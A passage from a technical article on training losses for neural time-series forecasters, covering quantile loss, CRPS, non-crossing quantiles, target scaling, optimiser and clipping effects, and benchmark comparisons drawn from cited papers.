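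The main danger of a bounded loss is that the network can learn almost nothing from real events. Suppose a new factory permanently raises a town's demand by 40 megawatts, and the loss levels off at residuals of about 10 megawatts. Every forecast is now 40 megawatts too low, but the loss has almost no slope at that residual, so further training on the new data barely changes the network. Absolute and Huber loss have a constant, nonzero slope at large residuals, so training would keep raising the forecasts until they reached the new level.

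## Quantile loss for medians, intervals and costly errors

Squared, absolute, Huber and lp loss train a network to predict one number for each future step, and they penalise errors in both directions equally. A planner often needs a range instead, or loses far more when a forecast is too low than too high. Quantile loss can handle both cases. For example, forecasts of the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles form an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome eight times in ten.

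### Training several levels at once

One way to get an interval is to train a network once for each level. Smyl (2017) suggested running a network several times with quantile loss to obtain a set of prediction intervals. Current forecasters usually do this with a single network that has K outputs for every future step, one per level. With nine levels and a horizon of 96 steps, that makes 864 outputs for each series. Training minimises the average quantile loss over all steps and levels:

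average loss = (1/(H × K)) Σₜ Σₖ QL(yₜ − qₜₖ; τₖ)

Here qₜₖ is the output for level τₖ at step t, and QL is quantile loss. The training data contain no quantiles, so each observed value is the target for all K outputs. The outputs differ because the slopes of the loss for positive and negative errors depend on the level.

The table gives the summed loss of two forecasts of a town's demand at the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

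| Forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Loss if demand is 100 | Loss if demand is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 120 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 |
| 99, 100, 101 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.1 + 5 + 8.1 = 14.2 |

The losses at 0.1 and 0.9 add up to a tenth of the interval's width, plus the full distance by which the outcome misses the interval. A network can therefore lower its loss by narrowing the interval after windows where demand is predictable and widening it where misses would be large.

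The sum also approximates a score for the whole predicted distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = 2 ∫ QL(y − q(τ); τ) dτ

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise, and the second integral runs over all levels from 0 to 1. Averaging over evenly spaced levels replaces that integral with a sum, so a network trained on summed quantile loss is trained on roughly half the CRPS. If all the outputs are the same number, the score reduces to the absolute error, which makes CRPS an extension of MAE to distributions.

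A few levels seem to be enough for this purpose. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, trained the same transformer with 9, 21 and 99 levels and tested it on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. The CRPS was 0.482, 0.481 and 0.480, respectively. But they scored all three versions only at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so the experiment didn't measure accuracy in the far tails. An operator who needs to forecast a one-in-a-hundred peak still has to train an output for it and check it separately.

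### From costs to a level

Suppose an electricity supplier loses 9 euros for every megawatt-hour it is short and 1 euro for every megawatt-hour it buys but doesn't need. The cost of a residual r is then 9r if the forecast is too low and |r| if it is too high. This is ten times the quantile loss at τ = 0.9, so the 0.9 quantile has the lowest expected cost. In general,

τ = (cost per unit too low) / (cost per unit too low + cost per unit too high)

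For the five equally likely demands used earlier (10, 11, 12, 13 and 54), a forecast of 54 costs 34 euros per hour on average, compared with 68 euros for the mean of 20 and 78 euros for the median of 12. The forecast of 54 is the cheapest, even though it is more than 40 megawatts too high in four hours out of five.

The best forecast can depend heavily on the cost ratio. In this example, it is 13 if a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, and 54 if a shortage costs five times as much. A developer who is unsure of the costs can train for several quantile levels and let the user pick one later.

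The direction of the penalty is also easy to get wrong. At τ = 0.75, quantile loss penalizes an underestimate three times as much as an equal overestimate, but Jadon and colleagues write the reverse. A supplier who followed their description would train at τ = 0.1, forecast 10, and pay 90 euros per hour.

The formula assumes that costs are proportional to the size of the error. That assumption fails if a large enough shortage causes a blackout, or if a contract caps the losses. With caps, the right target can be a Huber quantile, which minimizes the expected asymmetric Huber loss of Tyralis and colleagues. In their example, an investor is deciding whether to buy a house at a given price, with separate caps on the possible profit and loss. The investor should buy if the Huber quantile of the house's later value is above the price. The quantile level τ depends on taxes. If the state takes 30%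 of profits and gives no relief on losses, τ is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41.

### Bounded gradients and fragile tails

Quantile loss has a bounded slope, so a single huge fault can't dominate a training step, but high quantiles are still fragile. At τ = 0.95, an observation above the forecast produces a gradient 19 times as large as one below it.

The next table applies the earlier formula for upward faults, F(m) = τ/(1 − η), to normal noise. The shifts are in standard deviations of the clean noise, and the faults lie above all clean values.

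| Share of upward faults, η | Shift of the median | Shift of the 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 4% | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.07 | no limit |

Downward faults in 5% of targets would lower the 0.95 quantile by less than 0.03 standard deviations, so someone forecasting peaks mainly needs to look for faulty high readings. Removing these automatically is risky, because it could also remove the genuine peaks that the forecast is meant to predict.

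High quantiles also depend on few observations. A month of hourly data has only about 36 readings above the true 0.95 quantile. For n independent outcomes, the variance of a sample quantile is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n g²)

where g is the probability density at the quantile. Under normal noise, the 0.95 quantile needs about 2.8 times as much data as the median for the same precision, and the 0.99 quantile about 9 times as much. Under Laplace noise, the figures are 19 and 99.

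A simple check is to measure the share of outcomes in clean validation data that fall below the forecast. For a correct 0.95 quantile and 1,000 independent outcomes, this share should be 95%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Overlapping windows make the standard error larger.

### Quantiles that cross

The summed loss does not stop the output for τ = 0.9 from falling below the output for τ = 0.8. When the outputs cross like this, the forecast implies a negative probability for the values between them. Crossing is most likely where neighbouring quantiles are close together or the network has seen few similar windows.

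The easiest remedy is to sort the outputs after forecasting. This always lowers the summed loss of crossed quantiles, which is clear from another way of writing quantile loss:

QL = τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0)

Sorting doesn't change the total of the second terms, because they don't involve τ. The total of the first terms is lowest when the largest output goes with the largest level. For example, if the outputs for levels 0.8 and 0.9 are 105 and 103, swapping them lowers the total loss by 0.2 whatever the outcome. Sorting doesn't change the network, so it doesn't correct the poor estimates that caused the crossing.

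Wen and colleagues instead build a network whose outputs can't cross. For each step it produces a starting value b and K raw increments δ₁ to δ_K, and the quantile for the k-th level is

qₖ = b + (1/K) × [softplus(δ₁) + … + softplus(δₖ)]

The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is always positive, so each quantile is higher than the one before. The drawback is that changing the increment for one quantile moves that quantile and every higher one.

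### Levels just below one half

Quantile loss can also correct a bias in a point forecast. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the M4 competition's winning entry, which combined a classical smoothing model with a recurrent network. The competition scored point forecasts with two rescaled absolute errors, so absolute loss seemed a natural choice for the network's normalised data. Smyl instead used quantile loss, with τ typically between 0.45 and 0.49, because the forecasts tended to be too high in tests on past data. Under normal noise, this puts the target 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations below the median.

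Smyl's probable explanation was that the network learned from logarithms of the data, while the competition measured errors on the original scale. Taking logarithms doesn't bias an exact median, because the median of the logarithms converts back to the median of the data, but a network's estimate is never exact. An error of +0.2 on the log scale multiplies the forecast by 1.22, and an error of −0.2 multiplies it by 0.82. These factors average 1.02, so these errors cancel on the log scale but leave forecasts about 2% too high on average on the original scale.

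According to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*, Smyl's method was nearly 10% more accurate than the competition's combination benchmark and also had the most precise prediction intervals. These results are for the whole method, so the share due to the adjusted level is unknown. The adjustment is also specific to its setting. If a network forecasts too low, the level should be slightly above 0.5, and this bias can be checked on past data that the network hasn't trained on.

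### Rounding off the kink

Asymmetric Huber loss replaces the kink in quantile loss with a quadratic section. This smooths the gradient but changes the target from a quantile to a Huber quantile. Tyralis and colleagues show that the Huber quantile approaches the ordinary quantile as the threshold δ shrinks to zero. As δ grows, it approaches the expectile, which equals the mean at τ = 0.5. The expectile balances the weighted distances to values above and below it, instead of the weighted counts of those values.

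For the five demands at τ = 0.9, the quantile is 54 and the expectile is 40.9. The smoothed loss gives 52.2 with δ = 4 and 45.1 with δ = 20. Under normal noise, a smoothed "0.9 quantile" lies above only 84% of outcomes when δ is one standard deviation, and about 89% when δ is a tenth of that. Smoothing is harmless if δ is small compared with the noise, but a default of δ = 1 on standardised data may be too large.

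Nixtla, which maintains the NeuralForecast library, demonstrates a smoothed quantile loss on a classic series of monthly airline passenger numbers. The code raises the numbers for about 3% of the months, chosen at random, by two to four standard deviations. One network trains with this loss, and the other learns the mean and variance of a normal distribution by maximum likelihood. Over the last 12 months, which contain no added outliers, the MAPE was 3.5% for the smoothed loss and 14.0% for the normal likelihood.

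The intervals differed even more. For January 1960, when the true figure was 417,000 passengers, the first network's 80% interval ran from 401,000 to 432,000 and the second's from −124,000 to 905,000. The smoothed intervals contained 9 of the 12 outcomes, close to the intended 80%.

The demonstration uses one series and one run. It includes no network trained with ordinary quantile loss, so the advantage may come entirely from replacing the normal likelihood and not from the smoothing.

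### An early test with a Temporal Fusion Transformer

Jadon and colleagues compared 14 losses on a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting network with attention and recurrent layers. They used the UCI electricity data, the San Francisco traffic data, grocery sales from the retailer Corporación Favorita, and the daily volatility of financial assets. The table gives the errors at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for quantile loss and for Huber loss with δ = 0.5, and the error at the median for absolute loss.

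| Dataset | 10th, quantile | 10th, Huber | 50th, quantile | 50th, Huber | 50th, absolute | 90th, quantile | 90th, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.074 | 0.268 |
| Traffic | 0.108 | 0.287 | 0.315 | 0.354 | 0.259 | 0.232 | 0.433 |
| Grocery sales | 0.202 | 0.574 | 0.581 | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.274 | 0.522 |
| Volatility | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

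Quantile loss had the lowest error of all 14 losses at the 10th and 90th percentiles on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. At the median, it was roughly level with Huber loss on grocery sales and volatility, and better on electricity and traffic. But squared loss had the lowest median error on electricity (0.149), and log-cosh loss had the lowest on traffic (0.248) and grocery sales (0.374).

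Quantile loss wins in the tails almost automatically. If a network gives the same forecast at all three levels, its quantile losses at the 10th and 90th percentiles add up to twice its loss at the median. On electricity, the two tail errors for squared loss add up to 0.293, and twice the median error is 0.298. Absolute and Huber loss come similarly close. These networks apparently gave nearly the same forecast at all three levels, as the theory predicts, since their losses contain no level. The result confirms that a network needs quantile loss to produce quantiles, but it isn't evidence that quantile loss helps a network learn better.

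The median results are hard to interpret. Quantile loss at τ = 0.5 and absolute loss are minimized by the same forecast, yet training with quantile loss gave results about 20% better on electricity and 20% worse on traffic. Training the outer quantiles alongside the median may explain some of this difference. Chance may also explain some of it, since Jadon and colleagues used only 1,000 training samples and report one figure for each loss.

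### The usual choice in foundation models

Quantile loss has since become the most common loss for time series foundation models. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, list the losses of 24 of them:

| Loss | Models |
|---|---|
| Quantile, including three weighted versions | 14 |
| Squared | 4 |
| Likelihood, in one case with an added robust term | 3 |
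| Huber (Time-MoE) | 1 |
| Flow matching (Sundial) | 1 |
| Not identified (TimeGPT-1) | 1 |

The shift to quantile loss is recent. All eight models in the table from 2026 papers use quantile loss. Between versions, TimesFM switched to it from squared loss, and Moirai and Toto switched from likelihoods.

The first version of Moirai predicted a mixture of several probability distributions and was trained by maximum likelihood. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) switched to quantile loss in *Moirai 2.0* because, they say, the mixture worked less well in practice and complicated both the model and its training. The first version also had to draw about 100 samples per step to make a forecast. They add that quantile loss directly trains the quantiles people use, such as 0.9 for capacity planning, and that likelihood training can become unstable when there are outliers.

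This instability can occur with a normal distribution, whose negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant, log σ + r²/(2σ²), where r is the residual and σ is the predicted standard deviation. On a flat stretch of data, the network can keep lowering this loss by shrinking σ towards zero. If σ has reached 0.01 and the next residual is 1, the gradient with respect to the forecast has size r/σ² = 10,000, compared with at most 1 under quantile loss.

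Liu and colleagues also report GIFT-Eval scores after each change to the model. The scores are relative to a seasonal naive forecast, and lower is better.

| Version | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0 small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| New decoder-only architecture | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss in place of the mixture likelihood | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Multi-quantile decoding | 0.736 | 0.533 |
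| Final model, after further changes | 0.728 | 0.516 |

Switching to quantile loss lowered MASE by 12% and CRPS by 5%. This was the largest improvement in MASE of any step, but the new training data lowered CRPS more, by 10%. In the table, the new loss lowered MASE by 0.106, compared with 0.025 for the architecture and multi-quantile decoding combined, although the paper's abstract attributes most of the gains to those two steps.

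Surprisingly, a loss for whole distributions helped the point forecast most. The likelihood-trained network may have learned worse medians. Noise from drawing 100 samples could also contribute, but under normal noise this would raise the expected absolute error of a median forecast by less than 1%. The experiment changes the loss at only one point in the sequence, so the gain might differ with the old data or architecture.

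Moirai 2.0 forecasts long horizons one stretch at a time, feeding each forecast back as input for the next. It predicts nine quantiles for each step, and feeding back only the median would discard the uncertainty. With multi-quantile decoding, the model continues the series from each of the nine, which gives 81 candidate values for each new step, and takes nine quantiles of the pooled candidates. These quantiles can't cross because they come from a single sorted set.

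Quantile loss is popular partly because of how forecasting models are evaluated. GIFT-Eval reports MASE, which favours medians, and CRPS computed from quantile losses, so a network trained on summed quantile loss optimises nearly the same quantities that the leaderboard measures. That is a good reason to use the loss for GIFT-Eval, but a weaker one for a user who needs the mean.

### Flat forecasts of barely predictable series

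In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited the training objectives of 18 models and recorded what each objective trains its model to predict. They classified Time-MoE under squared error, with the conditional mean as its target, because they treat robust substitutes for squared loss as having the same target. This is true for symmetric distributions but generally not for skewed ones.

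They mainly study almost flat forecasts, which users can mistake for the output of a broken model. Their forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 American stocks showed this pattern. For a small transformer trained with squared loss, the spread of the forecasts across stocks was only 2.7% of the spread of the actual returns. When the same network forecast changes in trading volume, its forecasts had 39% of the actual spread.

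Most of this follows from how little of a return is predictable. Suppose the outcome is y = μ + ε, where μ is the conditional mean and ε is noise that no forecaster could predict. The best forecast under squared loss is μ, and the ratio of its standard deviation to that of y is the square root of the predictable share of the variance. If 1% of the variance is predictable, the standard deviation of this forecast is only a tenth that of the outcomes.

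Wan and colleagues found the same pattern for two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, across GIFT-Eval. Both forecasters kept about three quarters of the target's amplitude in the 65 tasks where simple fitted models explained at least 30% of the variance, but under 6% in the six tasks where the simple models explained less than 5%. The stock forecasts were too flat, however. Their correlation with actual returns was 0.046, which suggests that forecasts about 1.7 times as large would have had a lower squared error.

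Switching to absolute loss, Huber loss or quantile loss at τ = 0.5 doesn't fix flat forecasts. If the noise is symmetric, the median and the Huber mean are also μ, so the best forecast is just as flat. For a series that is hard to predict, a flat median with a wide interval between the outer quantiles is an appropriate forecast. For example, if returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the noise is normal and 1% of the variance is predictable, the median forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.1%, but the interval from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile is about 2.5 percentage points wide.

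An investor may care more about which stocks will do best than about the size of each return. None of the 18 objectives measures this ranking, because each one adds up losses for separate series or values. When Wan and colleagues trained directly on the correlation across stocks, the correlation rose from 0.046 to 0.124, but the forecasts varied 25 times as much as the actual returns. Combining squared loss with the correlation gave 0.126, and the forecasts varied 1.8 times as much as the returns. The MSE was still more than three times as high as with squared loss alone.

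## How data scale and the optimiser change what a loss does

Changing the loss can change a network's accuracy even when the data contain no outliers and the same forecast is best under every candidate loss. A network shares its weights across all its training series and trains for a limited number of steps. The loss affects how much each series influences those steps and how large the steps are near the minimum.

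### Why large series count for more

Series in one training set can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so many forecasters rescale each look-back window before the network processes it. A common method, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), subtracts the window's mean a and divides by its standard deviation b:

z = (y − a)/b

The network forecasts the next scaled value, ẑ, and the software converts it back to the original units as bẑ + a. Developers can compute the loss after this conversion, in original units, or before it, against a target scaled with the same a and b. In original units the residual is

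y − (bẑ + a) = b(z − ẑ)

which is b times the scaled residual. Squared loss is then b² times its value on scaled targets, and so is its gradient. For absolute and quantile loss the factor is b, and for lp loss it is bᵖ.

Take two series with b = 1 and b = 10 and the same scaled residual.

| Loss | Gradient of the larger series relative to the smaller | Larger series' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
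| Squared, original units | 100 | 99% |
| lp, p = 1.5, original units | 32 | 97% |
| Absolute or quantile, original units | 10 | 91% |
| Any of these, scaled targets | 1 | 50% |

Switching from squared to absolute loss in original units therefore raises the smaller series' share from 1% to 9%. This larger share alone may improve that series' forecasts.

These weights wouldn't matter if the network could give every window its own ideal forecast, because multiplying a window's loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. But the rescaling removes a and b from the input, so two windows with the same shape get the same scaled forecast. If the next scaled value is 0 in the smaller series and 1 in the larger one, squared loss on scaled targets gives a forecast of 0.5. Squared loss in original units gives a scaled forecast of 0.99, which is nearly perfect for the larger series and badly wrong for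 the smaller.

When Huber loss uses a fixed threshold δ in original units, the effect of a series' scale b on the gradient depends on the size of the residual. The threshold on the scaled residuals is δ/b, so δ = 1 stays at 1 for a series with b = 1 but becomes 0.1 for one with b = 10. If both have a scaled residual of 0.05, the larger series has 100 times the gradient with respect to the scaled forecast, as under squared loss. The ratio falls to 20 at a scaled residual of 0.5 and to 10 at 2, as under absolute loss.

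Stepka and colleagues prove that training on scaled targets removes the effect of scale altogether. If someone multiplies a series by c, its mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, and c cancels:

(cy − ca)/(cb) = (y − a)/b

The network has the same input and target as before, so the loss and its gradient are unchanged. With the same initial weights and batches, every training step is also identical. The invariance is only approximate if the code adds a small constant to b to avoid dividing by zero.

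The paper states this theorem for losses with a bᵖ factor, which excludes Huber loss with a fixed δ. However, the proof doesn't use that factor. The constant c cancels before the loss enters the calculation, so Huber loss on scaled targets is scale-invariant too.

Papers often leave out whether they compute the loss in original units or on scaled targets. Stepka and colleagues could determine this for 21 of the 24 foundation models in their survey, and 14 of those use original units. For absolute and quantile loss, PyTorch Forecasting uses original units and NeuralForecast uses scaled targets, so moving a project from one library to the other can change the weighting even though the loss has the same name.

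### Experiments with rescaled series

To isolate the effect, Stepka and colleagues trained a small transformer on three noiseless sine waves with standard deviations of about 1, 3.2 and 10, using squared loss and plain gradient descent. With targets in their original units, the network learned the largest wave about 50 times faster than the smallest. With scaled targets, it learned all three at a similar pace. The gap also disappeared in original units when the waves had equal amplitudes, so the smallest wave wasn't inherently harder to learn.

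A second experiment used eight real datasets, including electricity, traffic, solar power and air quality. Stepka and colleagues did 15 pairs of runs. In the first run of each pair, they multiplied four of the datasets by 10 and left the other four unchanged, and in the second they swapped the two groups. Each dataset was therefore used 15 times at each scale. The table gives the validation error, measured on scaled values and averaged over all of training.

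| Where the loss was computed | Dataset at scale 1 | Same dataset at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled targets | 1.965 | 1.965 |
| Original units | 2.593 | 1.899 |

Multiplying a dataset by 10 lowered its error, measured in the original units, by 27%, even though the forecasting problem was the same. The effect appeared in seven of the eight datasets, all except wind farms. With only eight datasets, the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.042, one-sided). The error is averaged over training, so it reflects both how fast the network learned and how accurate it became.

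### From pretraining to ordinary training

The practical question is how much this matters for a full-sized training run. Stepka and colleagues pretrained four forecasters from scratch on a mixed collection of 73 datasets, once with each version of the loss. The two versions had the same data order, initial weights and learning rate, and each result is an average over four seeds. Scaled targets gave a lower MASE in all 24 combinations of forecaster and benchmark. These are the results on GIFT-Eval:

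| Forecaster | Loss | MASE, original units | MASE, scaled targets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (small) | Quantile | 1.782 | 1.495 | −16.1% |
| Moirai 2.0 (small) | Quantile | 1.676 | 1.547 | −7.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (reduced) | Squared | 2.687 | 2.162 | −19.5% |
| PatchTST | Squared | 2.813 | 1.902 | −32.4% |

Stepka and colleagues report an average reduction of 18.8%. The two forecasters trained with squared loss gained more here, as the b² factor would suggest, but on the M1, M3 and M4 competition data, Chronos-2 gained more than TimesFM-2.5. The models were small and trained only briefly. Even with scaled targets, TimesFM-2.5 and PatchTST were worse than a seasonal naive forecast, which scored 1.824, so the gain for a fully trained model could be quite different.

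MASE scales each series' error separately, so it naturally suits a loss that weights series equally. Stepka and colleagues also report a weighted quantile loss that pools errors within each dataset before dividing by the total of the observed values, so series with large values dominate it. Scaled targets did better on that metric in 21 of 24 comparisons, all except Chronos-2 on M1 and Moirai 2.0 on M1 and M4.

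Scaling the targets helped much less in ordinary supervised training. It lowered MASE in 16 of 20 comparisons across five standard networks trained with absolute loss on competition data, and the average gain was 1.9%. Absolute loss weights series by b instead of b², which may explain part of the difference. Stepka and colleagues also fitted a separate network for each sampling frequency, so each network had less varied data.

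Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, independently tested the same change using PatchTST and five seeds. They evaluated it on customers or sensors and dates that were absent from training. With a 168-step input window and a 24-step horizon, scaled targets lowered the MSE on electricity data from 0.93 to 0.59. The MSE barely changed on solar power (1.31 to 1.30) or traffic (7.30 to 7.27). The traffic sensors in this dataset differ little, so there was less imbalance to correct.

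The electricity result is surprising because Berthelier and colleagues computed the MSE in original units, which gives large customers more weight. Training in original units matches that metric exactly but still did worse. They suggest that a network generalises better when it learns equally from small and large series. If so, the mismatched loss reduces the estimation error by more than the error the mismatch adds.

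The choice of a and b matters too. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, trained a 300-million-parameter transformer with quantile loss and changed only the rescaling. The version with the lowest training loss computed a and b partly from values the network was supposed to predict, and its forecasts weren't the best. A lower training loss under one rescaling than another therefore doesn't reliably indicate more accurate forecasts.

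Some of their versions also applied the inverse hyperbolic sine, which acts like a logarithm on large values and so limits the effect of outliers. This transform helped with one way of computing a and b and hurt with another. As with a logarithm, a network trained on the transformed values with quantile loss still learns to predict the same quantile, but one trained with squared loss no longer learns to predict the mean of the original values.

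### Step size near the minimum

The constant slope of absolute loss becomes a drawback near the minimum, where the slope of squared loss shrinks. Suppose the forecast is a single adjustable number that starts 0.3 below the target, and the learning rate is 0.2. The table shows the residual over four steps of gradient descent.

| Loss | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
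| Squared | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.108 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.154 | 0.123 |
| Absolute | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With a fixed learning rate, a forecast trained under absolute loss keeps jumping back and forth across the kink at zero error. A smaller rate makes the jumps smaller but also slows early training, so the usual remedy is to start with a high rate and lower it during training. Another remedy is to round off the kink by replacing |r|, where r is the forecast error, with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small constant.

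In *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, Scheidegger (2026) trained the same small network six times with Adam, changing only the loss. The network had to solve a textbook model of economic growth, and the residual measures how far its solution violates the model's optimality condition. Squared and log-cosh loss reached an average error of about 0.00014, while absolute loss stalled at about ten times that.

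Scheidegger's explanation for the stall, the constant gradient, can't be complete, because quantile loss also has a constant slope on each side of zero and was among the five losses that reached a lower error.

The result is also weak evidence about forecasting, because the problem has an exact solution, so the residuals can fall almost to zero. Electricity demand is never that predictable, and averaging over its noise smooths the kink in absolute loss. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the forecast is 0.1 below the median, 54% of outcomes lie above the forecast and 46% below. Their gradients mostly cancel, leaving an average slope of 0.08. At a distance of 0.01, the average slope is 0.008. The average gradient therefore shrinks near the minimum much as it does under squared loss. Individual batches still move the forecast back and forth, but with noisy data they do so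 under squared loss too, and both losses benefit from a falling learning rate.

### What Adam and gradient clipping change

Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so multiplying the loss by 100 leaves the steps almost unchanged. The versions of Huber loss that differ by a factor of two should therefore train a network almost identically under Adam. Adam also reduces the difference between squared and absolute loss near the minimum, because the running average shrinks along with the squared loss's gradients.

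But Adam can't correct the balance between series, because it operates on the batch gradient, where their contributions are already combined. If two series contribute 1 and 100 to the gradient for some weight, the larger one still accounts for 99% of the step after the total is divided by 101. When Stepka and colleagues repeated the sine-wave experiment with Adam, the network learned the largest wave in about 10 steps, the middle one in 20 and the smallest in 105. The smallest wave therefore took about 10 times as long as the largest, compared with 50 times in the original experiment. On scaled targets, the network learned all three in about 10 steps.

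Gradient clipping, which limits the size of gradients during training, has a similar limitation when developers apply it to a whole batch. If g is the batch gradient and γ the limit, the usual rule replaces g with

g × min(1, γ/|g|)

Clipping the gradient norm shortens the step without changing its direction. In the earlier batch of 99 residuals of 1 and one faulty target with a residual of 100, the fault supplies about half of the gradient under squared loss, both before and after clipping. Clipping does limit the damage from any single batch, which helps if most batches have no faults. For classifiers trained on wrong labels, *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites earlier work in which this kind of clipping alone didn't make networks robust.

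By contrast, training on half the squared loss, r²/2, with each example's slope clipped separately at δ is the same as training on Huber loss. The slope of r²/2 is r, and limiting it to the range from −δ to δ gives exactly the slope of Huber loss, an identity that also appears in a proof in *Weak-Lᵅ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026). In the batch above, with δ = 1, this clipping reduces the fault's share to 1%.

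Developers can also clip each example's gradient with respect to the weights. In linear regression this gradient is the residual times the inputs x, and *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) notes that limiting its length to γ gives Huber loss with a separate threshold for each example:

δ = γ/‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. An example with huge inputs gets a very low threshold. This protects against huge faulty inputs, which ordinary Huber and absolute loss don't.

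Per-example clipping takes more computation than batch clipping because the software needs a separate gradient, or at least its length, for every example. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, compared the two methods on a simple quadratic problem with heavy-tailed noise, in batches of 64. Per-example clipping did better at all three levels of tail heaviness, and heavier tails slowed batch clipping much more than per-example clipping.

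Clipping helps less when the noise has light tails. *To Clip or not to Clip* finds that, for least squares, clipping can't improve stochastic gradient descent when the noise is normal, though it can with other kinds of noise. This agrees with the earlier efficiency calculations for Huber loss.

### Learning how noisy each forecast is

Absolute and Huber loss treat a residual of 5 the same at every hour, but if some hours are much noisier than others, that residual may be ordinary in one hour and extreme in another. The network can instead predict a standard deviation σ alongside each forecast, with both trained using the normal likelihood from earlier, log σ + r²/(2σ²). The slope with respect to the residual r is then r/σ², so noisy hours count for less.

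Suppose every hour has the same mean and normal noise, with a standard deviation σ of 1 in half of the hours and 5 in the other half. The table gives the approximate variance of the mean estimated from n independent hours, assuming the network already has the correct σ for each hour.

| Training loss | Variance × n |
|---|---|
| Squared | 13 |
| Absolute | 4.4 |
| Normal likelihood, each term multiplied by σ | 2.8 |
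| Normal likelihood | 1.9 |

Mixing calm and volatile hours gives the noise a heavy tail, which is why absolute loss does much better than squared loss. Accounting for which hours are noisy works better still, and the normal likelihood still targets the conditional mean even if the noise is skewed.

*Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) applies this idea to three existing forecasters on five electricity price markets. It adds a second output for the scale of the noise, either as an extra final layer or as a parallel copy of the network. TimeXer and CrossLinear originally used squared loss, and Halo gives them the normal likelihood with each term multiplied by σ. Training treats this multiplier as a constant, so the slope becomes r/σ. In the earlier example of unstable training, with σ = 0.01 and a residual of 1, this lowers the slope from 10,000 to 100. The third forecaster, GCGNet, originally used absolute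 loss, and Halo gives it a Laplace likelihood.

| Forecaster | Average MSE, original | Average MSE, Halo | Average MAE, original | Average MAE, Halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.312 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| CrossLinear | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| GCGNet | 0.344 | 0.287 | 0.284 | 0.253 |

Halo was better in 28 of 30 comparisons, with average reductions of 2.6% to 16.5% in MSE and 1.7% to 11.0% in MAE. Both exceptions were for TimeXer on the German market. Extra tuning doesn't explain the gains for TimeXer, since Halo did about as well with the original settings. But every figure comes from a single training run, and the German market alone accounts for 58% of GCGNet's improvement in MSE.

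Part of the gain may come from a change in how scale affects each window's weight. All three forecasters rescale each window and then convert the forecast back before computing the loss, so squared loss weights a window of scale b by b² and absolute loss weights it by b. Halo also converts its noise estimate σ back, so b cancels in r/σ. The formulas imply that this lowers the weight from b² to b for TimeXer and CrossLinear, and from b to 1 for GCGNet. Cataldo didn't test the original losses on scaled targets, which would have separated this effect from the benefit of learning σ.

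Cataldo also cites a 2023 study by Stirn and colleagues in which learning the noise level made point forecasts worse in four networks, none of them for time series. A possible reason for the difference is that electricity prices have volatile and calm periods that a network can learn to recognise, while the data in that study lacked such periods.

Whether Halo helps with faults also depends on the noise being recognisable. If meter faults occur at random, the network can't identify from the window which targets to discount. It can only predict a larger σ for all of them, and under the normal likelihood the faults still move the best forecast as much as under squared loss. The Laplace version limits the shift, as absolute loss does.

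## Benchmark tests that change the loss

In most published tests that change only the loss, absolute or Huber loss does slightly better than squared loss. MAE usually improves more than MSE. The MSE results are more informative, because a shift of the forecasts from the mean towards the median can't alone explain them.

### Wikipedia page views

Chen and colleagues compared all five losses on linear autoregressions, which forecast the next hour as a weighted sum of earlier hours. They divided Wikipedia pages into three groups by total views in January 2024. They trained on the first 17 days of the month, tuned δ, τ and p on the next seven, and tested on the last seven.

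| Loss | RMSE, 100 to 1,000 views | RMSE, 1,000 to 10,000 views | RMSE, 10,000 to 100,000 views | MAPE, 10,000 to 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2.39 | 37.06 | 1,163.08 | 468% |
| Absolute | 2.53 | 10.91 | 142.44 | 152% |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 2.31 | 10.35 | 139.87 | 146% |
| Quantile, τ = 0.3 | 2.64 | 10.76 | 132.14 | 148% |
| lp, p = 0.5 | 2.32 | 10.03 | 129.28 | 134% |

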